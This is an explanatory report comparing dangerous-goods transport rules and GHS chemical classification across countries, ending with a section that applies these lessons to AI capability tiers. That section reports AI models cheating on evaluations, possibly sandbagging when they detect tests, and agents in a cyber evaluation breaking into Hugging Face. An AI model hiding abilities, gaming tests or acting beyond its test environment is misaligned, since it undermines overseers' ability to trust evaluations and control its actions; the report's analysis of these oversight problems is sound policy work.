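Many air shippers work from the *Dangerous Goods Regulations* of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association. The manual contains the ICAO rules along with stricter requirements that the airlines have added. Despite its title, it is not law, and the UN describes it as a "recommended standard" for some 340 member airlines. An airline can refuse cargo that doesn't meet the manual's requirements, but government inspectors enforce national law, which for air transport generally follows the ICAO text.

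Governments and airlines also publish variations from the ICAO rules. A state variation is a government's notice that its own rules differ from ICAO's, and shippers have to follow it for flights under that government's authority. An operator variation is an airline's own restriction, such as a refusal to carry a certain type of battery. It can only be stricter than the ICAO rules and applies only to that airline's flights, so a shipper whose package meets the ICAO rules may still have to look for another airline.

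### Sodium-ion batteries from 2022 to 2026

Sodium-ion batteries are an example of how long the whole process takes. Their entries first appeared in the 23rd edition, which the UN committee adopted in December 2022. The publication date below comes from a footnote in the American proposal, PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2026).

| Date | Step | Months since previous step | Months since UN adoption |
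|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | The UN committee adopts the changes | | |
| 8 October 2023 | The UN publishes the 23rd edition | 10 | 10 |
| 1 January 2025 | The air, road, rail and inland waterway rules apply; the sea rules become optional | 15 | 25 |
| 30 June 2025 | Deadline for domestic traffic in the EU | 6 | 31 |
| 1 January 2026 | The sea rules become mandatory | 6 | 37 |
| 10 February 2026 | The United States proposes to adopt the entries | 1 | 38 |

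PHMSA dates both steps for the sea rules a year earlier than the UN does. This is probably a mistake, because PHMSA still wrote in its December 2024 *Notice Of Enforcement Policy Regarding International Standards* that shippers would "soon" be following that version.

The longest wait was between publication and the modal rules taking effect on 1 January 2025. The committee had already adopted the changes for the 24th edition 26 days earlier.

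The American proposal was apparently still not final in August 2026. Public comments closed on 13 April, and IHMM then said the proposal was moving to internal review, with a final rule to come later. PHMSA announced 17 final rules in August in its quarterly newsletter, *Hazardous Matters July* (2026), but all belong to a separate deregulation programme.

The United States was also late in the previous cycle. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2024), the final rule that adopted changes in line with the 22nd edition, came out on 10 April 2024, more than 15 months into the period covered by ICAO's 2023–2024 edition. The current delay had reached 19 months by August 2026.

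American law requires the Secretary of Transportation to keep domestic rules generally consistent with the latest international standards. PHMSA proposed adopting the 23rd edition of the UN recommendations after the UN had already published the 24th. The rules for ships and aircraft were still based on the 23rd, so adopting the 24th would have made American trucking rules inconsistent with them. The bigger problem is that an American rule issued in late 2026 would be up to date for only a few weeks if the usual pattern holds, because ship and aircraft rules based on the 24th edition should then apply from January 2027.

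### Countries on older editions

The United States is far from the slowest country to update its rules. The UN's 2025 survey shows that countries base their rules on widely different editions of the UN recommendations.

| Country | Edition behind its national rules |
|---|---|
| Australia | 23rd (2023) for road and rail |
| Brazil | 23rd for air and sea, 22nd (2021) for other modes |
| South Korea | 20th (2017) for sea, 19th (2015) for road |
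| Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay | 17th (2011), through a regional agreement |
| China | 16th (2009) for its list and classification standards, parts of the 23rd for road |

China was revising its standards to match the 23rd edition. Rules that follow the 17th edition have no entry for sodium-ion batteries unless the government has added one separately. A box of them marked UN 3551 can therefore arrive at a port under a classification valid for sea transport and continue by road in a country whose rules don't list that number.

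The UN reports that uneven updating of inland rules is "still causing problems in international trade", especially when a journey combines several modes, but does not estimate the cost.

### Changes the United States rejected

Some differences between countries are deliberate. American law allows PHMSA to reject an international standard that it considers unnecessary or unsafe, or to set a stricter one in the public interest. In its 2026 proposal, the agency used this power to reject new sea rules for charcoal.

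Charcoal can heat itself until it catches fire, which would put it in Division 4.2. Under the older sea rules, a shipper could avoid this classification by showing that a sample passed UN test N.4 for self-heating. After several fires on ships, IMO stopped accepting the test for this purpose. It reasoned that one shipment often combines charcoal from several remote production sites, so its properties vary. Shippers must also let the charcoal weather for 14 days before loading.

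PHMSA kept the test. It argued that the fires involved unpackaged bulk charcoal, which is unlikely to travel to or from the United States, and that the new rules would burden sellers of barbecue charcoal without making anyone safer. It also knew of no domestic incidents that would justify the change.

This is a good argument against the cost of the new rules but a weaker defence of the test. If one sample can't represent a mixed shipment, packing the charcoal in small bags doesn't make the sample more representative. The disagreement also affects exporters, because a bag that passes the test can travel to an American port as unregulated goods, but passing no longer exempts it on an international voyage under the IMDG Code.

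The agency also declined to require marks and labels on battery-powered vehicles in closed packaging. It was concerned that the requirement would affect lawn mowers, scooters and wheelchairs, and asked the public whether the marks would help.

### More batteries for tradespeople

Another difference comes from an American exception called "materials of trade", which covers small amounts of dangerous goods that a business carries by road to do its own work. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2026), a separate final rule published on 4 August, raised the amount of lithium batteries allowed under this exception to help landscapers, builders, tree surgeons, caterers and entertainment companies that use battery-powered equipment. The rule took effect on 3 September.

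The higher limits do not change the batteries' class or the tests they must pass. A landscaper can carry more of them in a van without following the full rules, but must follow the air rules to send the same batteries by plane. ADR also exempts goods that a business carries for its main activity, so the American approach is unusual mainly in its limits.

Countries can reasonably set such limits themselves, since a gardener's van rarely crosses a border. But the danger in a fire is the same in any country, so a government that raises the limit still needs evidence that the larger load is safe.

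The August package also brought some rules closer to international standards. For example, it adopted a new definition of aerosols that includes containers holding only gas (Atkinson, 2026, *PHMSA finalizes HM-268 series of rules*).

### One package on one journey

Suppose a French company sent a crate of sodium-ion batteries to Ohio in September 2025. French road rules already listed the batteries as UN 3551. For the voyage, the company could follow either the old or the new IMDG Code, but only the new one had an entry for the batteries. The American rules had no entry and still referred to the old Code.

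In a December 2024 notice, the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) and the other federal agencies that enforce the rules promised not to penalize shippers who used the new International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) Technical Instructions or International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code for a journey that included an air or sea leg. On roads and railways, the promise covers shipping papers, marks and labels that follow those texts, provided that the right emergency response information travels with the goods. Some new fire suppression devices still need prior approval.

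PHMSA made a similar promise in the previous cycle, in its *Notice of Enforcement Policy Regarding International Standards* (2022). These notices keep goods moving but don't change the regulations, and the agency can withdraw them. A cautious carrier might reasonably refuse a shipment that is legal only because the regulator has decided not to act.

Other arrangements have a firmer legal basis:

- **Transition periods.** ADR normally gives shippers six months to switch to a new edition. The IMDG Code gives them a year in which they can use either version.
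- **Older equipment.** Under a new UN rule, packaging makers must put the specification mark on a part that users can't remove. Packaging marked the old way before 1 January 2027 can stay in use.
- **Combined journeys.** ADR accepts many packages marked and labelled under the sea or air rules if the road trip is part of a journey by ship or plane.
- **Multilateral agreements.** Two or more ADR countries can agree to depart from the rules on their own territory for up to five years, as long as safety does not suffer. They can use this to apply a future change early.

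A multilateral agreement helps only if every country on the route has signed it. A truck that detours through a country that hasn't signed must follow the ordinary rules there.

### Is non-binding text a good design?

Non-binding text is easier to agree on because a government can help write a rule without promising to follow it. The United States could let the new marks for battery vehicles go into the Model Regulations and decide later whether to require them at home. If the text had been binding, the United States would have had more reason to block the marks. Regulators for each mode of transport can also adapt the text to that mode's dangers, since a fire that a truck driver can escape may destroy an aircraft.

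Speed is a less convincing advantage of non-binding recommendations. ADR is binding and still changes every two years, because amendments take effect if its parties don't object. Most of the delay for sodium-ion batteries came after the UN committee had made its decision.

Some countries avoid the last step by adopting new editions automatically, as Brazil does for sea transport. This keeps their rules current, but they can't review each change before it becomes law. PHMSA's objections to the charcoal rules came from such a review. A government could also adopt new UN numbers and labels automatically and review only the changes that impose new costs or remove a test. Numbers and labels most need to match across borders, because a firefighter at a burning container may have little other information about what is inside.

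## How the EU, the United States and China adopted different parts of the GHS

Transport rules differ between countries partly because some governments update them later than others. Rules based on the GHS also differ because governments can choose which of its hazards to cover.

### The building-block rule

The GHS treats each hazard class, such as acute toxicity, as a building block that a government can adopt or leave out. Each category within a class is also a block, but the tenth edition of the United Nations text sets limits on the choice:

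- A government should not change the cut-offs of a category it adopts.
- If it adopts a category, it should also adopt every more severe category in that class.
- It may merge neighbouring sub-categories, such as carcinogenicity 1A and 1B, but should keep their original names or numbers.

A government can therefore adopt acute toxicity Categories 1 to 4 and leave out Category 5. It should not adopt Category 5 without Category 4, or lower the upper limit of Category 4 from 2,000 to 1,500 mg/kg. A few categories, such as the one for harm to breastfed babies, are not part of the sequence, and governments can adopt them separately.

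The choice of categories can also change how much evidence a company needs. Skin irritation has an optional Category 3 for mild irritants, which the usual laboratory test on reconstructed human skin cannot identify. A negative result in this test is enough to leave a substance unclassified for skin irritation if the government has left out Category 3, but the company needs more information if the government has adopted it.

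The GHS also leaves some other decisions to governments. A cleaner with an extreme pH is normally classified as corrosive, but the classifier also considers its acid or alkaline reserve, which is roughly how much base or acid is needed to neutralize the cleaner. Each competent authority can decide how large a reserve counts as significant. One country might therefore classify a cleaner as corrosive from these measurements, while another looks for further evidence.

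### Three sets of choices

The EU's CLP Regulation covers chemicals supplied to workers and consumers. The US Hazard Communication Standard covers only workplaces, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces it. China's GB 30000 series is a set of national standards, with one part for general rules and others for individual hazard classes.

| | EU | United States | China |
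|---|---|---|---|
| GHS edition | No single edition; the EU amends CLP regularly | Mainly the seventh, with parts of the eighth | Eighth for the general rules; fourth for the 2013 hazard-class parts |
| Acute toxicity Category 5 | Left out | Left out | Included under the UN scheme |
| Environmental hazards | Included, without some milder categories | Left out | Included |
| Local additions | Endocrine disruption and two groups of persistent chemicals | Combustible dust, among others | None in the original hazard-class parts |
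| Who classifies | Suppliers, unless an official entry applies | Manufacturers and importers | Suppliers, alongside a binding official catalogue |

According to ChemLinked's *China Solicits Comments on Draft GB 30000.1 General Specifications for GHS Implementation*, China's new general rules, GB 30000.1-2024, took effect on 1 August 2025. UL, a testing and certification company, noted that the parts on individual hazard classes still followed the fourth edition of the GHS and that the Chinese government planned to revise them. Until it does, suppliers in China have to use general rules from one edition and detailed criteria from another.

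The United States is also moving between editions of the GHS. OSHA's 2024 revision replaced rules based on the third edition. OSHA's *HCS 2024 Compliance date extension notice* (2026) gave companies until 19 May 2026 to evaluate substances under the new rules and delayed all later deadlines by four months, including the deadline for mixtures, which is now 19 November 2027. Mondaq's *OSHA Extends Hazard Communication Standard Compliance Dates* (2026) attributes the extension to OSHA not finishing its guidance in time. During the transition, a workshop can receive products labelled under either the old or the new rules.

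Neither the EU nor the United States is stricter in every respect. *Concept and overview of CLP after the revision* (Annys, 2025), a European Chemicals Agency presentation, lists the mildest category for flammable liquids among those missing from CLP. OSHA has adopted that category, so a solvent with a flash point of 70 °C needs a flammability warning in an American workplace but not under the ordinary EU criteria.

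### A solvent with an LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg

Suppose a factory makes a solvent with an oral LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg and no other known hazard. The table compares it with two solvents that are more toxic.

| Oral LD50 | EU | United States | China | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mg/kg | Category 3 | Category 3 | Category 3 | Division 6.1, packing group III |
| 1,000 mg/kg | Category 4 | Category 4 | Category 4 | Not classified as toxic |
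| 3,000 mg/kg | No category | No category | Category 5 | Not classified as toxic |

The 3,000 mg/kg solvent is in Category 5 of the UN scheme. Its label has the signal word "Warning" and the statement "May be harmful if swallowed", but no pictogram. China's acute toxicity standard, as copied in Standards of China's *GB 30000.18-2013* (2013), applies the UN scheme, so the solvent should have this warning in China. EU rules and American workplace rules don't include Category 5, so the solvent needs no toxicity warning under either.

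The solvent's LD50 is ten times the transport limit, so it can travel by road, sea or air without a toxic label, even if the importer has to add a toxicity warning before selling it in China.

Measurement error may affect the solvent's classification more than the choice of categories does. With the margin of error that Karmaus and colleagues found, an LD50 measured at 3,000 mg/kg could be from about 1,720 to 5,220 mg/kg. A second study might therefore put the solvent in Category 4 in all three places, or show that it needs no toxicity warning in any of them.

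If the solvent were also very toxic to fish, it would need an environmental warning in the EU and China and would travel in Class 9. The American workplace label would still not have to mention the hazard, so a worker who moved the solvent from its shipping drum to a smaller container could lose the only warning about its toxicity to fish.

### Official lists and self-classification

Countries can classify the same chemical differently even when they have adopted the same categories. The GHS sets criteria that suppliers apply themselves, which is called self-classification. UNITAR explains that this keeps the system from being limited to a list that could become outdated. Many governments still publish official classifications for some chemicals.

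In the EU, Annex VI of CLP contains harmonized classifications, which suppliers must use. The EU mainly harmonizes classifications for chemicals that can cause cancer, inherited genetic damage, reproductive harm or allergies of the airways. It normally also does so for the active ingredients of pesticides and biocides. Suppliers must still classify any hazard that a substance's entry does not cover. A binding entry can lead to litigation, as it did with titanium dioxide.

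A survey by UNITAR (2025) shows how much official lists vary.

| List | Entries | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU harmonized classifications | Over 4,700 | Yes |
| China's Catalogue | 2,828 | Yes |
| Canada | 1,375 | Yes |
| Australia | 6,375 | No |

Japan's list is also voluntary. One entry can cover a group of substances, so each list may cover more chemicals than it has entries.

A binding list makes suppliers in one country use the same classification, but it can make disagreements between countries harder to resolve. If China and the EU have different binding entries for the same chemical, a supplier that is sure one of them is wrong still has to follow the Chinese entry in China and the EU entry in the EU until the authorities change the wrong one.

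Self-classification leaves more room for suppliers to disagree. Two companies may have different studies, interpret the same study differently or sell the same substance with different impurities. A company may also prefer the milder of two defensible classifications because that makes the product easier to sell.

The EU is changing its rules to make such choices easier to see. Suppliers report their classifications to a public inventory run by the European Chemicals Agency. According to Annys, suppliers that depart from the most severe classification reported for a substance will have to explain why. The agency planned to start publishing suppliers' names in mid-2026, unless they successfully claim confidentiality. It can also flag entries that look incomplete, wrong or out of date.

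The redesigned inventory will also show the percentage of reports that support each classification. This is useful for finding outliers but can be misleading. A hundred importers may have copied one supplier's data sheet, and a single company that disagrees with them could be right because it has a new study.

### Hazards the EU added first

The EU has also added hazard classes that the GHS doesn't have. Two cover endocrine disruptors (chemicals that cause harm by interfering with hormones), one for human health and one for the environment. The others cover persistent chemicals that build up in living things and persistent chemicals that move easily through water.

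A company that sells an endocrine disruptor in both the EU and the United States may therefore need a specific warning only on the EU label. The American label may still mention a related hazard, such as harm to fertility, if the substance meets the criteria for it.

The building-block rule requires consistency where a government covers a hazard that is already in the GHS. The hazards for which the EU added classes had no GHS class, so the rule does not settle whether a government should add its own. Supporters of the EU's approach can argue that people should not have to wait for a worldwide agreement before learning about a serious hazard. The EU's experience could also help the UN write better criteria.

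The UN may later choose different criteria, and the EU would then have to change its labels again or keep its own version. To reduce this risk, the revised CLP Regulation requires the European Commission to promote criteria for these hazards at the UN.

The UN can add environmental hazards to the GHS before any region adopts them. Its 2025 report on the committee's work says that the committee agreed criteria for chemicals that contribute to global warming, and that these criteria went into the eleventh edition.

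The 2024 revision also changed which data the EU uses to classify substances with several constituents, such as essential oils. For hazards such as cancer, the EU now generally uses data on the harmful constituents, not tests on the whole substance. Chemically unmodified plant extracts are exempt, but the EU will review the exemption after five years. For other substances with several constituents, a test that finds no cancer hazard from the whole substance may no longer prevent a cancer classification in the EU, although it could still count elsewhere.

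The EU has amended *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (2024) since adopting it, and the consolidated text on the EU's legal website is dated 23 December 2025. Earlier guidance may give old deadlines, so companies should check the dates for the 2024 changes.

### How often official lists disagree

*Classified Chemicals in Accordance with the Globally Harmonized System* (Yazid, Ta and Mokhtar, 2020) compares official lists from the EU, Japan, Malaysia and New Zealand for three hazards whose classification often depends on expert judgement.

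| Hazard | Share of classifications that were the same |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 54% |
| Inherited genetic damage | 66% |
| Harm to reproduction | 37% |

The team called this "moderate" consistency. That seems generous for reproductive harm, where the lists differed more often than they agreed. Commercial pressure on suppliers can't directly explain the differences, because authorities published these classifications.

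The study suggests that differences in building blocks and data sources may contribute to the disagreements. Some disagreements may be minor. For example, if one country splits carcinogenicity Category 1 into 1A and 1B and another does not, a strict comparison could count their results as different even though both mean the evidence is strong.

These percentages cover only chemicals that authorities had chosen to classify. Susa-Anderson (2017), in *Observations*, counted 240 substances on Malaysia's list and 4,623 on the EU's. Comparisons between official lists therefore leave out most chemicals on the market, including many that only suppliers have classified.

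An earlier comparison by Chemwatch, a chemical data company, covered more substances. According to a mailing-list message from Sullivan (2013), it reviewed 12,452 substances on lists from Europe, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, and found very little overlap between any two lists. The low overlap shows a gap in coverage more than a disagreement, since two authorities can only disagree about a chemical that both have reviewed.

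There is less evidence on how often suppliers disagree. Annys reports that the EU inventory contained about 680,000 classifications, but that the redesigned version would have about 380,000 from the same data because it ignores differences that affect only the label. The old inventory therefore exaggerated the differences between suppliers, but these totals do not show how many substances still have conflicting hazard classifications.

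### Should countries have this much choice?

Governments can choose which parts of the GHS to adopt, so they can join without changing the powers of every regulator. Some workplace agencies, for example, have no authority over environmental hazards, and a system that required adopting every part could exclude them. The GHS guide from UNITAR cites an estimate that the system was still not operational in more than 120 countries. Requiring every government to adopt every category would probably make that problem worse.

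Leaving out the mildest categories can also keep labels focused on more serious hazards. A 70 kg adult would need to swallow about 210 g of the 3,000 mg/kg solvent to reach the rat LD50. A government could reasonably decide that warning of this hazard would distract from a more important warning. However, someone is more likely to drink a solvent by accident in a kitchen than in a locked factory store.

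The main argument against letting countries choose which parts of the GHS to adopt is that a missing warning becomes hard to interpret. A worker can't tell from the label whether a chemical is harmless to fish or the country's workplace rules don't cover aquatic hazards. Companies also have to prepare different labels and safety data sheets for different markets, which is harder for a small exporter than for a multinational.

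With common cut-offs, a Category 3 warning means the same thing wherever governments follow them. They help less with cancer and reproductive harm, where authorities may disagree about what the evidence shows. For these hazards, sharing the studies and the reasons for each decision would probably help more than requiring every country to adopt Category 5.

Governments can also coordinate while still choosing which parts of the GHS to adopt. The United States and Canada both aligned their workplace rules mainly with the seventh edition and added parts of the eighth. The UN encourages each sector, such as workplaces or consumer products, to use the same set of categories worldwide. Until that happens, suppliers could state on the safety data sheet which GHS hazards the local rules leave out, so that readers don't mistake a missing warning for evidence of safety.

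## What hazard classification suggests for AI capability tiers

Developers of the most capable AI models now sort them into tiers too. They run evaluations in which a model attempts tasks such as finding a security flaw in software. They use the results to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer or the law requires stronger safeguards. Like a dangerous goods class, this judgment has major consequences, including for who may use the model and whether work on it can continue.

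Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presents its capability tiers as a version of the dangerous goods rules, so the comparison is this report's own. It holds better for some features than for others.

### What triggers a duty

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two tiers, High and Critical. A model in the High tier generally needs safeguards before release, while one in the Critical tier also needs them during development. A model can reach the Critical tier for cyberattacks by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help.

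OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but a score doesn't automatically determine the tier. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores together with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were, and can ask for deeper research before it makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes four thresholds, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but doesn't list tests for them. Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations in 2024 because they could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. It now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, though it doesn't promise to follow its recommendations if competitors don't.

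The European Union's AI Act of 2024 starts from the size of the training run. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is:

Training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, so the presumption applies. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

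Company and legal tiers can classify the same model differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company meets European and Californian requirements, uses legal compute thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them.

### Assigning a tier before the tests are finished

Like the default table for fireworks, the compute rule assigns a category from facts that are easy to measure and lets the company argue for a milder one. A fireworks importer can challenge the default with a bonfire test, but the Act doesn't prescribe a test that would prove an AI model is an exception. The developer has to give the Commission "sufficiently substantiated arguments", which the Commission can reject.

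OpenAI has also assigned tiers as a precaution. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a later model, Astra. Its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, reports that further evaluations confirmed the Critical tier.

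In Astra's case the precaution was right, and it gave OpenAI more than three weeks to prepare. But the case also exposed a gap in the 2025 framework, which required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but listed none. The UN system, by contrast, sets packing rules for Division 1.1 explosives before anyone needs to ship them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the framework in August, with Astra already close to the threshold.

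As with fireworks, defaults that are too mild are harder to notice. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which may give the small model much of the large one's ability with far less compute. Such a model could be under the EU limit and still be dangerous. The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the limit, but someone has to spot the model first.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

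Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. The closest parallel in hazard classification is a detonator that is classified as 1.1B or 1.4S depending on its packaging. Version 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos followed in November, according to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

OpenAI's framework separates a model's capabilities from its safeguards better than the old GHS explosives chapter separated an explosive from its packaging. To measure capabilities, the company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, which is like testing an explosive without its packaging. It then writes a separate report on the safeguards for the planned release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes repeating the assessment as a model moves from a sealed research environment to employees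 and then to the public.

This suggests that a tier should always specify the configuration it applies to, including the safeguards, the tools and the users. Otherwise, a reader could assume that a result obtained with safeguards also holds without them. A thief who copies the model's parameters can remove the safeguards, much as a storekeeper can take detonators out of their dividers.

The parallel with test 6(d), the unconfined package test, is weaker. A package that passes will behave much the same next year, but people keep looking for new ways around AI safeguards. Anthropic cites these "continually adaptive attackers" as a reason it can't guarantee that its protections will always be good enough.

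### A score of 11 hours or 270

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the result ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cases in which the model cheated.

If a law required extra safeguards at 40 hours, the scoring rule alone would determine whether the same model was covered. The UN faced a smaller version of this problem when it set the time limit for flash composition.

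Neither way of counting is clearly right. A model that cheats hasn't shown it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success exaggerates its skill at ordinary work. But getting around a test's rules is also an ability, and possibly a more worrying one. A regulator could require both figures and use the more severe one for safety decisions, as laboratories do with the two trials in the UN gap test. Whoever sets the rule should do so before the test, because afterwards everyone knows which result it gives.

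### Who approves the tier

Developers mostly judge their own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Its policy requires an outside review only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a model has passed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report covering it omits important information. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it thinks a model needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

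AI developers classify their own models, as consignors do with paint, whereas explosives need government approval. That is beginning to change as places such as Illinois start to require outside auditors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a blog post relaying Politico's account, says a draft federal bill from Anthropic would require independent evaluators to register with the US Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

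That condition is weaker than the American rule that explosives laboratories may not depend financially on manufacturers. An evaluator paid a fixed fee may still want the next contract. Anthropic's own policy is a little stricter than that condition, since the reviewers it chooses should not rely entirely on AI developers for their income. With only a few large developers, it may be hard to find experienced evaluators who could afford to lose one as a client.

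InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. He also wants independent auditors to have access like that of employees, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Such auditors could see a company's failed tests as well as the ones it chose to submit, which would help with a problem that the explosives rules never solved.

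### A powder doesn't know it is in a laboratory

The comparison fails most clearly when a model can tell that someone is testing it. Being observed doesn't change how TNT reacts in a steel tube, but a model that detects a test might hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow its instructions only during the test.

Developers say this problem is growing. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of evaluations as they improve, and today's main methods of checking their behaviour to become less reliable. Anthropic warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. These are expert expectations, not measurements of how often models detect or manipulate tests, but a company has little commercial reason to cast doubt on its own safety tests.

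The problem affects reassuring results more than alarming ones. A model that breaks into a well-protected system has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, be holding back, or have been given poor instructions by the testers. A "−" result has a similar weakness if the sample never ignited, but an explosives laboratory can usually see when that happens.

Repeating the test helps less than it does with chemicals, because a model that recognizes a test could give the same misleading answer every time. Under its framework, OpenAI can respond to sandbagging by finding a test method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. The company also monitors the reasoning that models write out before they answer, since a plan to cheat is easier to catch if it appears there. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model will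 do.

Some models can also act outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolated test environments alone. Explosives laboratories protect their staff by starting with tiny samples, but a small test of a capable model isn't necessarily safe.

### Abilities that change after the test

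Giving a model better tools, or software that helps it plan, can make it more capable without changing the model itself. OpenAI therefore treats any single evaluation as "a lower bound" on what the model might do in use.

OpenAI reconsiders a model after a significant change, such as letting users train it further or releasing its parameters. A model derived from one below the High tier ordinarily needs no extra safeguards unless there is reason to believe that its abilities have grown significantly. This is classification by analogy, and it carries the same risk that small differences will add up from one model to the next. OpenAI's framework has no numerical threshold for reclassification, unlike the battery rules, which set figures for when a new design needs new tests.

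Anthropic's experience shows why a numerical threshold is hard to set. One way to meet its threshold for automated research is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double speed, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). To apply the threshold, Anthropic must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July, and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

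The whole policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The UN would normally complete less than a quarter of one revision cycle in that time.

### No common manual or reference sample

The AI field has no agreed equivalent of the UN Manual, no reference sample that every laboratory tests, and no trials between laboratories like those that BAM runs. The scale of harm also differs between developers' documents. OpenAI's framework concerns the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model over a foreseeable, imminent risk to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

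Pachocki has proposed a common measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Its logarithm is:

Log-perplexity = −(sum of log p) / number of tokens

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. Pachocki expects new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, and wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they are better at monitoring models.

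The measure has serious gaps, several of which Pachocki lists. Developers use different data, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Perplexity also misses improvements made after the initial training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart. Tiers based on perplexity alone would have ranked them as near equals.

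Perplexity could still be useful for screening, much as a chemist uses oxygen balance to decide whether a substance needs explosives tests. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

A trial between laboratories would be easier to organize for AI models. BAM has to make sure every participant receives the same powder, but a developer can give several groups access to the same version of a model. If their results differed by more than chance would explain, the cause would have to be the procedure, such as the instructions, the tools or the scoring.

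### Should there be a shared test manual?

The main argument for a manual is that companies can't easily compare their safety decisions. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September, which hurt its competitive position, without knowing whether other developers applied similar standards. A common method would make it harder to gain an advantage by choosing lenient tests. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company's call for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Anthropic also recognizes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

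The main objection is that today's tests are too immature to put into law. Pachocki notes that the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by the time of GPT-4, because models had reached the top of the scale. A company could also train its models to do well on a published test. Once a law names a test, companies may make passing it their goal, even after researchers find that it misses the danger. The UN took about ten years to add test 6(d) after Canada first pointed out the gap, while AI developers release new models every few months.

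Supporters can reply that a manual could set rules for reporting instead of fixing the test questions. A laboratory would have to report which version of the model it tested, the tools used, the number of attempts and how it counted cheating. These rules would go out of date more slowly than the tests. The law could then require an evaluation and name who judges it, while a technical body kept the manual up to date. The UN Manual already works partly this way, since authorities can vary the details of a test.

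The drawback of flexibility is that it leaves more to judgement. OpenAI accepts that interpreting any shared standard will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". For explosives, a competent authority usually makes that judgement. A flexible manual that AI developers interpreted themselves would add little to the present system, so who decides matters at least as much as the tests.

Another worry is that a company could use a passed test as a defence after an accident. According to InfoCom, Amodei's proposal would keep companies liable for harm even if they had met every requirement.

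Some critics want a ban instead of tiers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would avoid having to decide which safeguards are enough for such a model. But an inspector would still need to tell whether a particular model was too powerful, and a model that can recognize a test could hide its power from the inspector too.
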